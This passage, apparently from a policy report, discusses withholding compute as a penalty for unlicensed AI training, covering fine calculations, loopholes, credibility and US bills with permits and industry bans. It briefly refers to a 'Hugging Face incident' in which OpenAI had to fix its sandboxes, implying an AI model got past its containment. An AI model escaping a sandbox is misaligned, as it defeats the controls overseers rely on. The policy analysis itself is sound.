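Regulators can also withhold compute to punish a past violation, which could greatly reduce the fines they need. Suppose the firm in the running example earns $300 million a year from licensed training. Banning it from large-scale compute for three years would cost it $900 million. At a 50% chance of punishment, deterring the unlicensed run would take a fine of just over $100 million with the ban, compared with just over $1 billion without it. A ban can also hurt a foreign developer whose money no court can seize, if the developer depends on chips or cloud services from the country that imposes the ban.

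The threat is weak against a firm that owns all the chips it needs, or that expects one prohibited run to make it so powerful that it won't need permission again. A violator could also set up a new company with a clean record. Regulators could give new companies a small computing allowance and raise it after each successful audit, but this would give established developers an advantage over honest newcomers. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may try to use this kind of state control for their own benefit.

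A bar on using compute must also be credible. After the Hugging Face incident, a regulator could hardly have cut off all of OpenAI's compute, because that would have shut down services that many people and businesses use. The regulator could instead have withheld compute for new training runs until outside inspectors confirmed that the company had fixed its sandboxes. OpenAI itself stopped training the research model, but it also decided when to resume its other work. A regulator with this limited sanction could have made that decision.

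Members of Congress have proposed several combinations of prevention and punishment. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further and would require developers to get a permit for "advanced" AI work and give a new department complete access to their data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years.

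The employment ban applies conditional access to people instead of chips. It could deter an engineer whose savings are too small for a fine to matter, and someone who knows how to repeat a prohibited run could not work at the laboratories where that would be easiest. But the ban applies only in the United States, so an engineer who can't work there for ten years may take that knowledge to a developer abroad.
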